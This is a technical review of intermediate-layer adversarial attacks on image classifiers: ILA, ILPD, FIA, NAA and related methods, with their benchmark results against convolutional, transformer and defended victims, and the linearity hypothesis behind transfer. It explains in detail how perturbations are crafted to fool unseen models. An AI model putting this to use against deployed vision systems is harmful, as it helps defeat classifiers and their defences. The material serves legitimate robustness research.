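The baseline attack ran for 20 steps, and ILA had the same total, with ten baseline steps to obtain the guide and ten of its own. The table gives victim accuracy with ResNet-18 as the source model, first under the baseline alone and then under ILA guided by that baseline. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

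| Baseline | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 44.4% → 27.5% | 45.8% → 27.7% | 58.6% → 35.8% |
| MI-FGSM | 33.8% → 30.6% | 35.1% → 30.4% | 45.1% → 37.7% |
| TAP | 31.6% → 28.4% | 32.7% → 28.5% | 41.6% → 36.8% |
| FGSM | 63.6% → 42.6% | 64.9% → 44.6% | 66.5% → 55.5% |
| DeepFool | 87.4% → 43.7% | 89.1% → 43.8% | 89.3% → 50.7% |

In the I-FGSM row, ILA used layer 4 (counting from 0), the third of ResNet-18's four main blocks. The source model's accuracy rose from 3.3% to 7.6%, so the attack became a little weaker on the network that produced it. It became much stronger on the other networks, as one would expect if ILA reduces overfitting to the source.

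ILA's steps were three times as large as those of I-FGSM, but this does not appear to have given it an unfair advantage, because larger steps did not help I-FGSM. On a sample of 1,600 images, SENet-18's accuracy under I-FGSM was 44.9% with the original step size and between 45.6% and 47.2% with steps four to ten times as large. For MI-FGSM, larger steps made transfer clearly worse.

The rows for FGSM and DeepFool are less impressive than they look. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary, so its images barely fool the source model and seldom fool other models. Much of ILA's gain over DeepFool may come from using more of the perturbation budget. With FGSM as the baseline, Huang and colleagues ran ILA at ResNet-18's last layer, which outputs the logits, rather than at a hidden layer. The resulting accuracies are close to those of plain I-FGSM, which suggests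 that the extra steps account for most of the improvement.

They also tested ILA with the Carlini–Wagner attack, another method that looks for small perturbations. SENet-18's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 41.7%. Every percentage reported for this attack is a multiple of 1/96, so the test probably used only 96 images, and a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

### What makes a good guide

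A baseline attack that transfers better is not necessarily a better guide for ILA. MI-FGSM transferred better than I-FGSM when each was used alone, but ILA did better with I-FGSM as its guide for all twelve pairs of source and victim models that Huang and colleagues tested.

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*, found the same reversal on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 source and a perturbation budget of 0.03. They reported the attack's average success rate over ten victim models, so higher numbers here mean a stronger attack.

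| Baseline | Alone | With ILA |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 25.3% | 56.5% |
| PGD | 29.0% | 57.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 34.9% | 54.4% |
| TAP | 42.9% | 62.9% |

Of the four attacks, MI-FGSM is the second best when used alone but the worst when used as a guide. Li and colleagues suggest that momentum makes the baseline overfit less, but that this benefit shrinks once the attacker uses the image only for its direction. TAP is the best in both uses, so a baseline that transfers well can also be a good guide.

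The length of the baseline run has a similar effect. Li and colleagues made adversarial images on a VGG-19 and tested them on a wide ResNet, and then did the reverse, using CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Running I-FGSM for longer improved transfer without ILA, but when ILA was added, guides from about ten steps worked best and those from longer runs became steadily worse. They conclude that the early I-FGSM images overfit less to the source model. This fits the first intuition behind ILA, that the baseline only has to provide a rough direction. Further baseline steps may refine that direction in ways that are useful only against the source model.

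### Choosing the layer without the victim

An attacker using the projection loss still has to make an important choice of layer. The 2018 paper by Huang and colleagues lists results, again as accuracies, for every layer they tried in ResNet-18, using the flexible loss and an I-FGSM guide.

| Layer | ResNet-18 (source) | SENet-18 | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first convolution) | 12.3% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 44.5% |
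| 1 (normalization) | 12.6% | 36.5% | 38.5% | 46.0% |
| 2 (block 1) | 15.4% | 42.6% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| 3 (block 2) | 12.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% | 43.8% |
| 4 (block 3) | 7.4% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 36.1% |
| 5 (block 4) | 5.5% | 42.4% | 43.2% | 57.0% |
| 6 (logits) | 6.0% | 43.4% | 44.9% | 58.0% |
| I-FGSM, no ILA | 3.3% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Layer 4 works best against all three victims. Attacking one block later loses most of the advantage over I-FGSM, although it strengthens the attack on the source model. A poorly chosen layer can even make transfer worse than under plain I-FGSM. With SENet-18 as the source, ILA at the first block left ResNet-18 with 49.6% accuracy, compared with 36.8% under I-FGSM.

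An attacker cannot read the best layer off a table like this without access to the victims. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of it in the source model alone. Their procedure runs ILA once for each candidate layer. For each resulting image x + r, it then measures at every layer k how much farther ILA moved the hidden values than the baseline did:

‖h_k(x + r) − h_k(x)‖ / ‖h_k(x′) − h_k(x)‖.

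Plotting this ratio against k gives a disturbance curve for each candidate. A ratio of 2 means ILA moved that layer twice as far as the baseline did. Most curves peak at the layer ILA was run on. The rule is to choose the latest layer whose curve still peaks, which is layer 4 in ResNet-18.

The 2018 paper justifies the rule on the grounds that a peak means the attacker can change the layer's output a lot, and that the layers after it tend to dampen the disturbance. With a late layer, fewer layers remain to do this, so more of the disturbance affects the network's output. In the 2019 paper, Huang and colleagues instead explain the advantage of middle layers by how nearly linear the rest of the network is.

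In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ten I-FGSM steps could use at most two thirds of the budget, whereas ILA's larger steps could use all of it. Part of any ratio above 1 may therefore come from a larger pixel change rather than better use of the hidden layer. This affects the rule less, since the rule depends on where the curve peaks, not how high it is.

In the main tests, the rule picked the best layer or one nearly as good. With I-FGSM or MI-FGSM as the baseline, Huang and colleagues found that it picked the best layer for every victim when the source was ResNet-18, SENet-18 or DenseNet-121. With GoogLeNet as the source, it picked layer 9, while layer 3 would have lowered victim accuracy by another 0.4 to 1.3 points. That loss is small compared with the 23-point rise in ResNet-18's accuracy, from 35.2% to 58.2%, when moving from layer 9 to layer 10 in the 2018 results for GoogLeNet. The largest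 miss was 7.3 points, for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which is only seven images if that test did use 96.

These results probably make the rule look somewhat better than it is. Huang and colleagues evaluated it on the same four networks in which they had noticed the pattern, all of them convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They also read the peaks off a graph. For DenseNet-121, they chose layer 7 in 2018, although layer 6 was usually slightly better, and chose layer 6 in 2019 with the projection loss.

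Li and colleagues later used the same procedure for VGG-19 and ResNet-50. They also tried ILA at other layers of both networks, and even the worst layer gave better transfer than the baseline. Early layers therefore do not always give poor results, as they did in SENet-18. However, Li and colleagues used the projection loss and many more steps, so the difference may not be due to the networks.

Some parts of a layer also matter more than others. In a 2018 experiment, Huang and colleagues ran ILA separately on each of the 256 channels in ResNet-18's third block, where a channel is the set of values that one filter produces across the image. Attacks on channels whose values varied more across the dataset tended to transfer better to GoogLeNet. They took this as a sign that these channels carry information that both networks use. However, they did not directly measure what the networks have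 in common, and channels with a wide range of values may simply be easier to change by a large amount.

### ImageNet and later tests

On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues compared ILA with two attacks designed for transfer, TAP and DI²-FGSM. DI²-FGSM, from Xie and colleagues, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. Each attack was also the baseline that provided ILA's guide, so the comparison is between the attack alone and the attack followed by ILA. The source model was Inception-v3, the budget was 0.06, and the table gives accuracy on 5,000 images.

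| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| ILA guided by TAP | 16.3% | 21.7% |
| DI²-FGSM | 50.2% | 54.6% |
| ILA guided by DI²-FGSM | 26.7% | 29.3% |

Huang and colleagues produced the TAP results with their own implementation of the attack. The conference version of their paper lists TAP at 36.3% and 40.7% and ILA at 15.2% and 20.1%, an advantage of about 21 points for ILA. They later found a mistake in how they had normalized the images. The corrected figures, shown in the table, reduce ILA's advantage to 5.2 points on Inception-v4 and 4.3 points on Inception-ResNet-v2. ILA's gain over DI²-FGSM is about 24 points in both versions. For all of these results, they ran ILA at the layer that worked best on the victim models, which a real attacker would have to guess.

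Li and colleagues also found that ILA improves on I-FGSM. They ran ILA for 100 steps using code from Huang and colleagues, and counted only images that the models had classified correctly before the attack. With a budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-100 and VGG-19 as the source, ILA raised average success across four victims from 43.1% to 77.5%. On ImageNet, it raised the average from 25.3% to 56.5%, as in the table of guides above, and from 55.3% to 94.9% at a budget of 0.1. ILA also helped when they limited the L2 norm of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, raising average success from 47.2% to 73.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 54.8% to 74.7% on ImageNet. Because the L2 limit restricts the total size of the perturbation, these results make it harder to attribute ILA's gain to larger pixel changes.

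The recent benchmark by Wang and colleagues is less favourable. With a ResNet-50 source, ILA's success rate averages 34.5% over the twelve victims, compared with 21.7% for I-FGSM and 33.1% for MI-FGSM. The published average for ILA, which includes the source, is 37.7%, but the individual results give 39.4%. ILA beats MI-FGSM by about 11 points on each of two convolutional victims, VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2, but does worse on Inception-v3 (33.4% against 37.4%) and on the vision transformer ViT (12.8% against 14.5%).

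Li and colleagues had found a much larger gain over MI-FGSM with the same type of source network, and in their tests ILA also clearly outperformed MI-FGSM on Inception-v3. They used a smaller budget and ran ILA for 100 steps, while the benchmark's standard setting is ten. ILA may need the extra steps to reach its full advantage, and the choice of layer may also have contributed to the difference. Several newer attacks on hidden features score far higher than ILA in the benchmark.

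## Later attacks that choose the direction or the features better

ILA takes its guide only from the last image that the baseline attack made and ignores the images from earlier steps. It also doesn't check which hidden values matter for the correct label. Later attacks try to fix one or both of these weaknesses.

### Fitting a guide to the whole baseline run

An attacker who runs I-FGSM for ten steps has ten altered images and knows the source model's loss on each. Li and colleagues used all of them in their 2020 attack. Write dₜ for the hidden-layer change after step t and Jₜ for the loss at that step. The attack looks for a list of weights w, one per hidden value, that predicts the loss from the change:

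minimize Σₜ (w · dₜ − Jₜ)² + λ‖w‖².

This is ridge regression, in which the λ term penalizes large weights. The penalty is necessary because a middle layer of ResNet-50 has about 200,000 values and ten steps give only ten changes to fit, so countless sets of weights would fit perfectly. The solution is

w = (DᵀD + λI)⁻¹Dᵀj,

where the rows of D are the changes, j lists the losses and I is the identity matrix. The attacker then maximizes w · (h(x + r) − h(x)), just as ILA does with v. The fitted weights serve as a linear stand-in for the upper part of the network.

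In the earlier two-value example, the baseline moved the hidden values by (3, 1), and ILA gave a higher score to a change of (5, −2) than to the same (3, 1) change. Suppose the baseline passed through (1, 1) on the way, with a loss of 2 there and 3 at the end.

| λ | Weights w | Score of (3, 1) | Score of (5, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 1.50) | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| 1 | (0.76, 0.65) | 2.94 | 2.53 |
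| 10 | (0.50, 0.25) | 1.75 | 2.00 |

The first move, which changed both values equally, produced most of the loss, and moving the first value two units further added only 1. With a small λ, the regression therefore gives the second value more weight than ILA does, and (5, −2) no longer scores highest. As λ grows, w shrinks and its direction approaches that of 2 × (1, 1) + 3 × (3, 1) = (11, 5), the sum of the changes weighted by their losses. This direction is closer to ILA's guide, and (5, −2) scores highest again.

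For any λ, w is a weighted sum of the recorded changes, so the regression only combines directions that the baseline has already found. With a one-step baseline, it gives the same guide as ILA.

In practice the fit matters little. With VGG-19 as the source model on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues found that small values of λ gave poor transfer, while large values all did about equally well. Average success was 79.55% at λ = 10, the best value, and 79.38% as λ went to infinity. They adopted the infinite limit because it avoids inverting a matrix. Their main results therefore use a loss-weighted sum of the changes, each first scaled to the same length.

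This sum transfers better than ILA's guide, but most of the improvement over I-FGSM comes from ILA. On ImageNet with a budget of 0.03, the sum raised average success over ten victim models from ILA's 56.5% to 60.4%. The gain was smaller with TAP as the baseline (62.9% to 64.2%) and almost disappeared at a budget of 0.1, where ILA leaves little room for improvement. Combining the changes from an I-FGSM run and a PGD run raised success at a budget of 0.03 to 62.8%.

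### What the choice of regression shows

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) extended this work in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression* and named the attack ILA++. They compared ridge regression with support vector regression, which ignores prediction errors below a set tolerance, and the elastic net, which adds a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. The table gives average success over ten convolutional victims, with a ResNet-50 source and three budgets.

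| Attack | 16/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 48.4% | 27.5% | 11.7% |
| ILA | 87.5% | 60.0% | 27.3% |
| Ridge regression | 88.6% | 63.4% | 30.6% |
| Support vector regression | 88.7% | 64.0% | 31.6% |
| Elastic net | 80.8% | 50.1% | 21.1% |

The elastic net does worst. Making its weights sparser lowered its success rate at 8/255 from 50.1% to 32.0%, so a guide that relies on only a few hidden values evidently transfers poorly.

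Ridge and support vector regression are fairly similar here because Guo and colleagues regularized both very strongly. They set λ to 10¹⁰, which again reduces ridge regression to the loss-weighted sum. Equally strong regularization reduces support vector regression, in its standard form, to nearly a plain sum, in which every step counts equally. The plain sum does slightly better, so averaging over the baseline run seems to help more than predicting the loss accurately.

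They also tested whether the size of the hidden-layer change matters as well as its direction. When they divided the change by its length, so that the score depended only on the angle, ridge regression's success rate at 8/255 fell from 63.4% to 25.7%, slightly below I-FGSM. Size alone is not enough, though. When they fitted the weights to random pixel noise instead of a baseline attack, the average hidden-layer change was larger than under I-FGSM (2,078 against 1,921), but the success rate was only 21.3%. At 16/255, however, the noise-fitted weights reached 51.1%, slightly above I-FGSM, so a large budget can partly make up for a poor direction.

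Later steps of one baseline run produce nearly identical perturbations and add little information. Guo and colleagues therefore ran PGD ten times from different random starts, which raised the success rate at 8/255 from 64.0% to 66.1% with support vector regression. Ten runs of LinBP, which ignores some ReLUs when it computes gradients, gave 72.2% with ridge regression, compared with 52.7% for LinBP alone.

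### Perturbation decay

ILA's score allows sideways drift even when the guide is well chosen. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, measured the harm from this drift on CIFAR-10. Their source and victim were VGG-19 networks with the same lower part, so a given image produced the same hidden-layer change in both.

Among changes that went equally far along the guide, those that drifted further sideways raised the victim's loss less. ILA's change had a cosine of about 0.90 with its guide, an angle of roughly 26 degrees, so the sideways part was nearly half as long as the part along the guide. A smaller change pointing straight along the guide did more damage to the victim.

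An attacker cannot simply forbid drift, because there may be no image within the budget that moves the hidden values further in exactly the guide's direction. The method that Li and colleagues proposed, intermediate-level perturbation decay or ILPD, instead searches for the direction and the size together:

maximize J(g(h(x) + (1/γ)(h(x + r) − h(x))), y) subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε.

At each step, the attacker computes the hidden-layer change, divides it by γ, and measures the loss the upper part of the network gives at this reduced change. If the reduced change is already harmful, the actual change goes γ times as far in the same direction. Setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary attack, and Li and colleagues used values from 2 to 10.

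In the toy network, the image (0.45, 0.55) moves the hidden values from (0.8, 0) to (0.35, 0.10), which is just enough for the label "dog". With γ = 2, ILPD evaluates the midpoint (0.575, 0.05) instead. The logits there are 0.575 for "cat" and about 0.39 for "dog", so the label would still be "cat". ILPD therefore continues the search for an image that would fool the network with only half of its hidden-layer change.

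Unlike in ILA, the attacker runs the upper part, with all its ReLUs, at every step. Because the upper part is not linear, a change γ times as large may not do γ times the damage, and may not increase the damage at all. Li and colleagues therefore avoided very large values of γ.

The ImageNet experiments used a ResNet-50 source, a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps. The 13 victims included four vision transformers. ILPD succeeded 57.1% of the time on average, compared with 47.0% for ILA++, 28.6% for MI-FGSM and 22.4% for I-FGSM. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, ILPD reached 62.8%, compared with 58.9% for ILA++. The best γ was 10 on ImageNet and about 3.3 on CIFAR-10. These values were measured on the same victims as the main comparison, which probably inflates ILPD's results slightly, but every tested value above 1 did better than the ordinary attack.

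In the experiment with the shared lower part, ILPD produced a smaller hidden-layer change than ILA but raised the victim's loss further, to 4.54 compared with 4.08. The link that Guo and colleagues found between the size of this change and transfer is therefore only a tendency, and a better direction can make up for a smaller change.

ILPD is also much less sensitive to the choice of layer. With ResNet-50 as the source, cutting the network at any of the first eleven places gave an average success rate above 53%. The first cut gave 53.1%, even though it leaves almost none of the network in the lower part. Most of ILPD's advantage therefore does not depend on finding a special middle layer.

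Li and colleagues argue that I-FGSM soon makes the source model far more wrong than the victim at the point where the attacker computes the gradient, and that the two networks' gradients then diverge. They attribute the improvement to the reduced change, which keeps the source's predictions closer to the victim's. Across ten pairs of VGG-19 networks, the gradients agreed better under ILPD than under I-FGSM, especially after the first 20 steps.

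### Weighting the hidden values by importance

Other attacks obtain their direction without running a baseline attack at all. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Importance-aware Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, start from the idea that some hidden values respond to the object in the picture, while others respond to patterns that only one network uses. An attack that disturbs all of them equally wastes effort on the second kind. Their method, FIA, works as follows:

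1. Make 30 copies of the clean image and set a random 30% of the pixels in each to zero.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of the true class's logit with respect to the hidden values.
3. Add up the 30 gradients and scale the result to length 1. This gives a weight Δⱼ for each hidden value hⱼ.
4. Change the pixels with ten MI-FGSM steps to minimize Σⱼ Δⱼ hⱼ(x + r).

The attack weights each hidden value by its gradient, averaged over randomly masked copies of the image. It lowers values with positive weights, which support the true class, and raises values with negative weights. Masking removes fine detail but leaves the object recognizable, so gradients tied to the object should stay similar from copy to copy while the others fluctuate. For example, if three copies give gradients of (2, 3), (2, −2) and (2, −1) for two hidden values, the average is (2, 0), and only the first value keeps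 any weight.

Transfer was much worse when Wang and colleagues took the weights from the clean image alone instead of averaging them over masked copies, or when they used no weights and only maximized the hidden-layer change. Using more copies helped up to about 30, but masking half the pixels destroyed too much of the image.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Neuron Attribution-Based Attacks*, objected that FIA's gradients can still misjudge importance because of saturation. Once a feature is strongly present, changing it a little may hardly affect the output, so its gradient is close to zero even though the network relies on it. Their attack, NAA, follows the network's output while the image brightens from completely black, b, to its normal state, x. If F is the output for the true class, the attribution of hidden value j is

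Aⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂hⱼ)(∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα,

with both derivatives taken at the partly brightened image b + α(x − b). The first derivative measures how strongly the output depends on the hidden value, and the second how strongly the hidden value depends on pixel i. By the chain rule, the attributions of all the hidden values in a layer add up to F(x) − F(b). This is close to F(x) if the network gives almost no score to a black image.

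Computing this exactly would take nearly a million gradients at each point along the path. Zhang and colleagues simplify it by assuming that the two derivatives vary independently along the path. The attribution then becomes a product of two averages:

Aⱼ ≈ (hⱼ(x) − hⱼ(b)) · Gⱼ,

where Gⱼ is the average of ∂F/∂hⱼ over 30 images between black and normal. This needs only one gradient per image.

The independence assumption can fail. For example, if the output's sensitivity to a hidden value is 2 in the first half of the path and 0 in the second, while the hidden value grows at a rate of 1 and then 3, the true attribution is (2 × 1 + 0 × 3)/2 = 1, but the product of the averages is 1 × 2 = 2. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by noting that the derivatives come from different parts of the network, but both depend on the same image. The simplified attributions also need not add up to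 the output.

NAA then minimizes the total attribution of the altered image, Σⱼ (hⱼ(x + r) − hⱼ(b)) · Gⱼ. Zhang and colleagues tried giving negative attributions more or less weight than positive ones, and emphasizing either large or small attributions, but treating all attributions equally worked best.

With equal treatment, NAA has the same form as FIA. Since h(b) does not change during the attack, NAA pushes the hidden values along −G, as FIA pushes them along −Δ. Both use ILA-style scores with a fixed guide. They differ mainly in the images they average over, which are randomly masked copies for FIA and darkened copies for NAA.

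Zhang and colleagues compared the attacks using Inception-v3 as the source model, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. In the table, NRDM maximizes the unweighted distance at one hidden layer. The last column gives results for an Inception-v3 network trained to resist transferred attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-v2 | Defended Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
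| MI-FGSM | 41.1% | 39.9% | 32.7% | 16.0% |
| NRDM | 61.3% | 53.9% | 50.8% | 9.8% |
| FIA | 83.2% | 79.1% | 71.6% | 36.1% |
| NAA | 85.0% | 82.4% | 77.1% | 50.5% |

Weighting the hidden values improves greatly on NRDM, but NAA beats FIA by only 2 to 6 points on ordinary victims. NAA's lead on the defended network is 14.4 points, which probably overstates its advantage. Wang and colleagues masked 10% of the pixels instead of 30% when attacking defended models, and reported 43.9% for FIA on this kind of victim. Using that figure would reduce NAA's lead to 6.6 points.

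Two newer attacks build on these ideas. The Blackbox Feature-driven Attack (BFA) computes its weights from images that it collects during an iterative attack. The weights are meant to separate features that only the source model uses from those that other networks share. The Pixel2Feature Attack (P2FA) changes the hidden values directly, according to their importance, and then searches for pixels that reproduce the changed values.

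### How these attacks compare in the 2026 benchmark

The benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who are not the group behind FIA, tests all these attacks under the same conditions. Its printed average for BFA is 71.6%, but the individual results average 71.1%. ILA's printed average is also inconsistent with its individual results, so the averages below are recalculated from the individual results. The table also includes RPA, a variant of FIA that masks patches of several sizes instead of single pixels, and DANAA, a variant of NAA that follows a curved path instead of a straight one.

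| Attack | 3 convolutional victims | 4 transformers | 5 defences | All 12 victims | With source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 33.1% | 38.3% |
| ILA | 55.6% | 25.1% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Regression guide (2020) | 48.2% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 28.4% | 33.8% |
| FIA | 59.1% | 24.7% | 31.8% | 36.2% | 41.0% |
| NAA | 52.8% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 36.9% | 40.6% |
| DANAA | 79.6% | 41.3% | 43.0% | 51.6% | 55.1% |
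| RPA | 82.7% | 52.2% | 46.2% | 57.3% | 60.2% |
| ILPD | 81.8% | 60.6% | 45.5% | 59.6% | 62.5% |
| P2FA | 93.2% | 69.5% | 48.8% | 66.8% | 69.3% |
| BFA | 90.4% | 73.5% | 52.3% | 68.9% | 71.1% |

ILA, FIA and NAA are barely better than MI-FGSM, and the regression guide is worse. The newer attacks are much better, including RPA and DANAA, which keep the basic approach of FIA and NAA. How the attacker calculates the weights therefore seems to matter at least as much as attacking a hidden layer.

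Other kinds of attack do better than hidden-layer attacks in the benchmark, however. MEF, which searches for adversarial images where the loss stays high under small further changes, averages 77.5% with the source included. OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, reaches 91.2%. The attacks also differ in how much computation they use. For instance, ten steps of FIA require thirty additional gradients to set the weights.

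### Why the early papers reported larger gains

Part of the difference comes from the number of steps. The 2020 regression attack beat ILA by 4 points when run for 100 steps, but trails it by 6 points in the ten-step benchmark. Its guide comes from a whole baseline run, so having few steps may hurt it more.

The choice of baseline also made early gains look larger. The regression attack's main comparison was with I-FGSM, which it beat by 35 points on ImageNet. In the same tests, it beat MI-FGSM used alone by about 26 points.

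The victims have also changed since the early papers, which mostly tested convolutional networks, sometimes with adversarially trained versions of them. In the benchmark, ILA beats MI-FGSM by 6 points on ordinary convolutional victims but by only about 2 on transformers, and it loses by about 2 on the defences. Averaging over all twelve victims hides most of the advantage the early papers measured.

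None of this fully explains the poor results of FIA and NAA. Both papers already used ten steps, a budget of 16/255 and MI-FGSM as a baseline. With a ResNet-152 source, FIA raised the success rate on Inception-v3 from MI-FGSM's 57.2% to 85.3%. In the benchmark, with a ResNet-50 source, FIA raised it only from 37.4% to 40.2%. The source model, the choice of layer or details of the code may account for some of the gap.

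The benchmark's version of NAA seems weaker than the original. It fools its own source model only 84.7% of the time, compared with 93% to 98% in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With ResNet-50 as the source, NAA fooled Inception-v3 57.4% of the time in the ILPD paper and 38.2% in the benchmark, although the ILPD test used half the budget. The ILPD test did, however, use 100 steps. The benchmark is a useful comparison under one set of conditions, but its low scores for older attacks may understate what those attacks can do.

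### Vision transformers

The newer hidden-layer attacks transfer from convolutional source models to transformer victims. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) reran several of them with a budget of 16/255. With a ResNet-50 source, BFA averaged 72.8%, P2FA 68.1% and ILPD 61.0% on four transformers, all within 2 points of the benchmark's figures.

Success varies widely with the source and the type of transformer. Each cell below gives the average success over eight victims, four of them transformers, followed by the result on ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer.

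| Source model | ILPD | P2FA | BFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.5% / 46.1% | 81.3% / 39.4% | 82.2% / 49.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 76.2% / 55.0% | 89.4% / 57.7% | 87.9% / 66.6% |
| VGG-16 | 76.7% / 32.9% | 63.5% / 15.2% | 76.2% / 30.4% |

ViT-B/16 is the hardest model to fool in every case. Visformer, which combines transformer and convolutional layers, is much easier. With ResNet-50 as the source model, BFA succeeds 86.1% of the time against Visformer and 49.5% against ViT-B/16. An average over "transformers" can therefore overstate how well these attacks work on a plain transformer. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the source model, since P2FA is the best of the three from ResNet-152 and clearly the worst from VGG-16.

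Shaar and colleagues' attack does better still, with 71.3% on ViT-B/16 from ResNet-50. It maximizes the ordinary loss but makes its changes in the compressed representation used by an image generator. The comparison is not quite fair, because the attack only discourages changes above the budget instead of forbidding them. The image quality they report (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels) corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.077 per pixel value, above the budget's maximum of 0.063.

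The evidence is weaker when the source model is a transformer. The ILPD paper tested transformer sources in 2023 with the same budget and victim models as its main ImageNet experiment, and excluded the source model from each average.

| Source model | ILA++ | NAA | ILPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 47.0% | 46.4% | 57.1% |
| ViT-B | 29.8% | 43.5% | 46.6% |
| DeiT-B | 23.7% | 35.4% | 44.3% |
| Swin-B | 13.2% | 21.4% | 36.8% |

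All three attacks transfer less well from the transformers, and ILA++'s transfer drops the most. ILPD again does best, although Li and colleagues fixed its layer in advance and chose the best layer for each of the other two.

The 2026 benchmark includes one attack with a hidden-layer objective on a ViT source, FDAP, which makes middle-layer features more alike. It averages 44.2% on the twelve victims. ATT, which instead adjusts the gradients inside the transformer, averages 60.9%, and LL2S, which randomly varies parts of the network such as its attention heads, averages 73.6%. Neither the benchmark nor the ILPD paper reports MI-FGSM from the same transformer sources, so it is unclear how much a hidden-layer objective improves on an ordinary attack from those sources.

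## The linearity hypothesis, premise by premise

All of these attacks rely on transfer, but measuring their success rates does not explain why a perturbation made on one network should fool another. Early explanations attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which might leave small pockets of misclassified images around every clean one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are instead vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

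The linearity hypothesis explains transfer with two premises. The first is that networks are close enough to linear for tiny changes to many pixels to add up to a large change in the output. The second is that networks trained for the same task learn similar linear weights, so a perturbation that exploits one network's weights also works against another's. The first premise is enough to explain why adversarial examples exist, but explaining why they transfer requires both.

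### How small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the score w · x. A perturbation r changes that score by w · r. Under a budget ε, the most damaging choice moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The score then changes by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight.

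A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. If every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255 (about 0.031), a perturbation whose signs match the weights shifts the score by about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. Both perturbations change every pixel value by the same amount, but the matched one has 55 times the effect. In a two-class model, the matched perturbation would lower a class's probability from 70% to about 47%, while the random one would lower it by less than half a percentage point. This explains how a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail on a much fainter adversarial perturbation.

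The advantage over random signs is √n when the weights are of equal size, so it is 28 for an MNIST digit and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Larger images are not necessarily easier to attack, because a classifier with more inputs may learn smaller weights and may also have larger clean scores. The attack's success depends on the size of the shift relative to the gap between the scores of the competing classes.

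Goodfellow and colleagues confirmed that linear models are vulnerable. They trained a logistic regression model, which has no hidden layers, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM's assumption of linearity holds exactly for this model, which misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the FGSM images at ε = 0.25. That perturbation is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits.

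### Three senses of "linear"

Whether the argument extends to deep networks depends on what "linear" means. A ReLU network is piecewise linear by construction. Pixel space splits into regions within which no ReLU switches on or off, and each region has its own linear map plus a constant. This holds however small the regions are and however much their maps differ, so piecewise linearity alone cannot explain adversarial examples.

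A network is nearly linear within the budget if

f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + Jr whenever ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the matrix J holds the gradients of the logits at the clean image. Such a network may have many regions within the budget, provided that its slopes hardly change between them. This is the sense that the first premise needs.

A much stronger claim is that one linear map approximates the network over the whole dataset, so that f(x) ≈ Wx + b with the same W for every image. Goodfellow and colleagues use a loose version of this claim to explain transfer.

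The toy network from earlier shows that one of these senses can hold without another. The gap between its "cat" and "dog" logits is 0.5h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose an attacker starts from the "cat" image (0.6, 0.4), lowers the first pixel by ε and raises the second by the same amount. The gap is 0.4 − 1.5ε until ε reaches 0.1, when the second hidden unit switches on. After that it is 0.8 − 5.5ε. A linear approximation at the clean image predicts that the label will flip at ε ≈ 0.27, but it flips at about 0.145. The network is therefore far from linear within a budget of 0.15, and its nonlinearity helps the attacker.

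Yet the same network resembles a single linear map in that the signs of the gap's gradient never change. The gradient is (1, −0.5) when only the first hidden unit is on, (3, −2.5) when both are on and (2, −2) when only the second is on. FGSM would therefore choose the same perturbation for every "cat" image, just as it would for a linear classifier. An attack based on signs can work on a network whose slopes vary widely, so its success is only weak evidence of near-linearity.

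### Premise 1: networks are linear enough

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that engineers choose ReLUs because nearly linear behaviour makes training easier, and that they tune networks with S-shaped units so that those units mostly stay in their straight middle section. If these choices make networks nearly linear, an attack derived for linear models should also damage deep networks.

They tested this with FGSM on several kinds of model, including maxout and radial basis function (RBF) networks. A maxout network is piecewise linear because each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input. An RBF network responds strongly only near particular stored points, which makes it very nonlinear.

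| Model | Dataset | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
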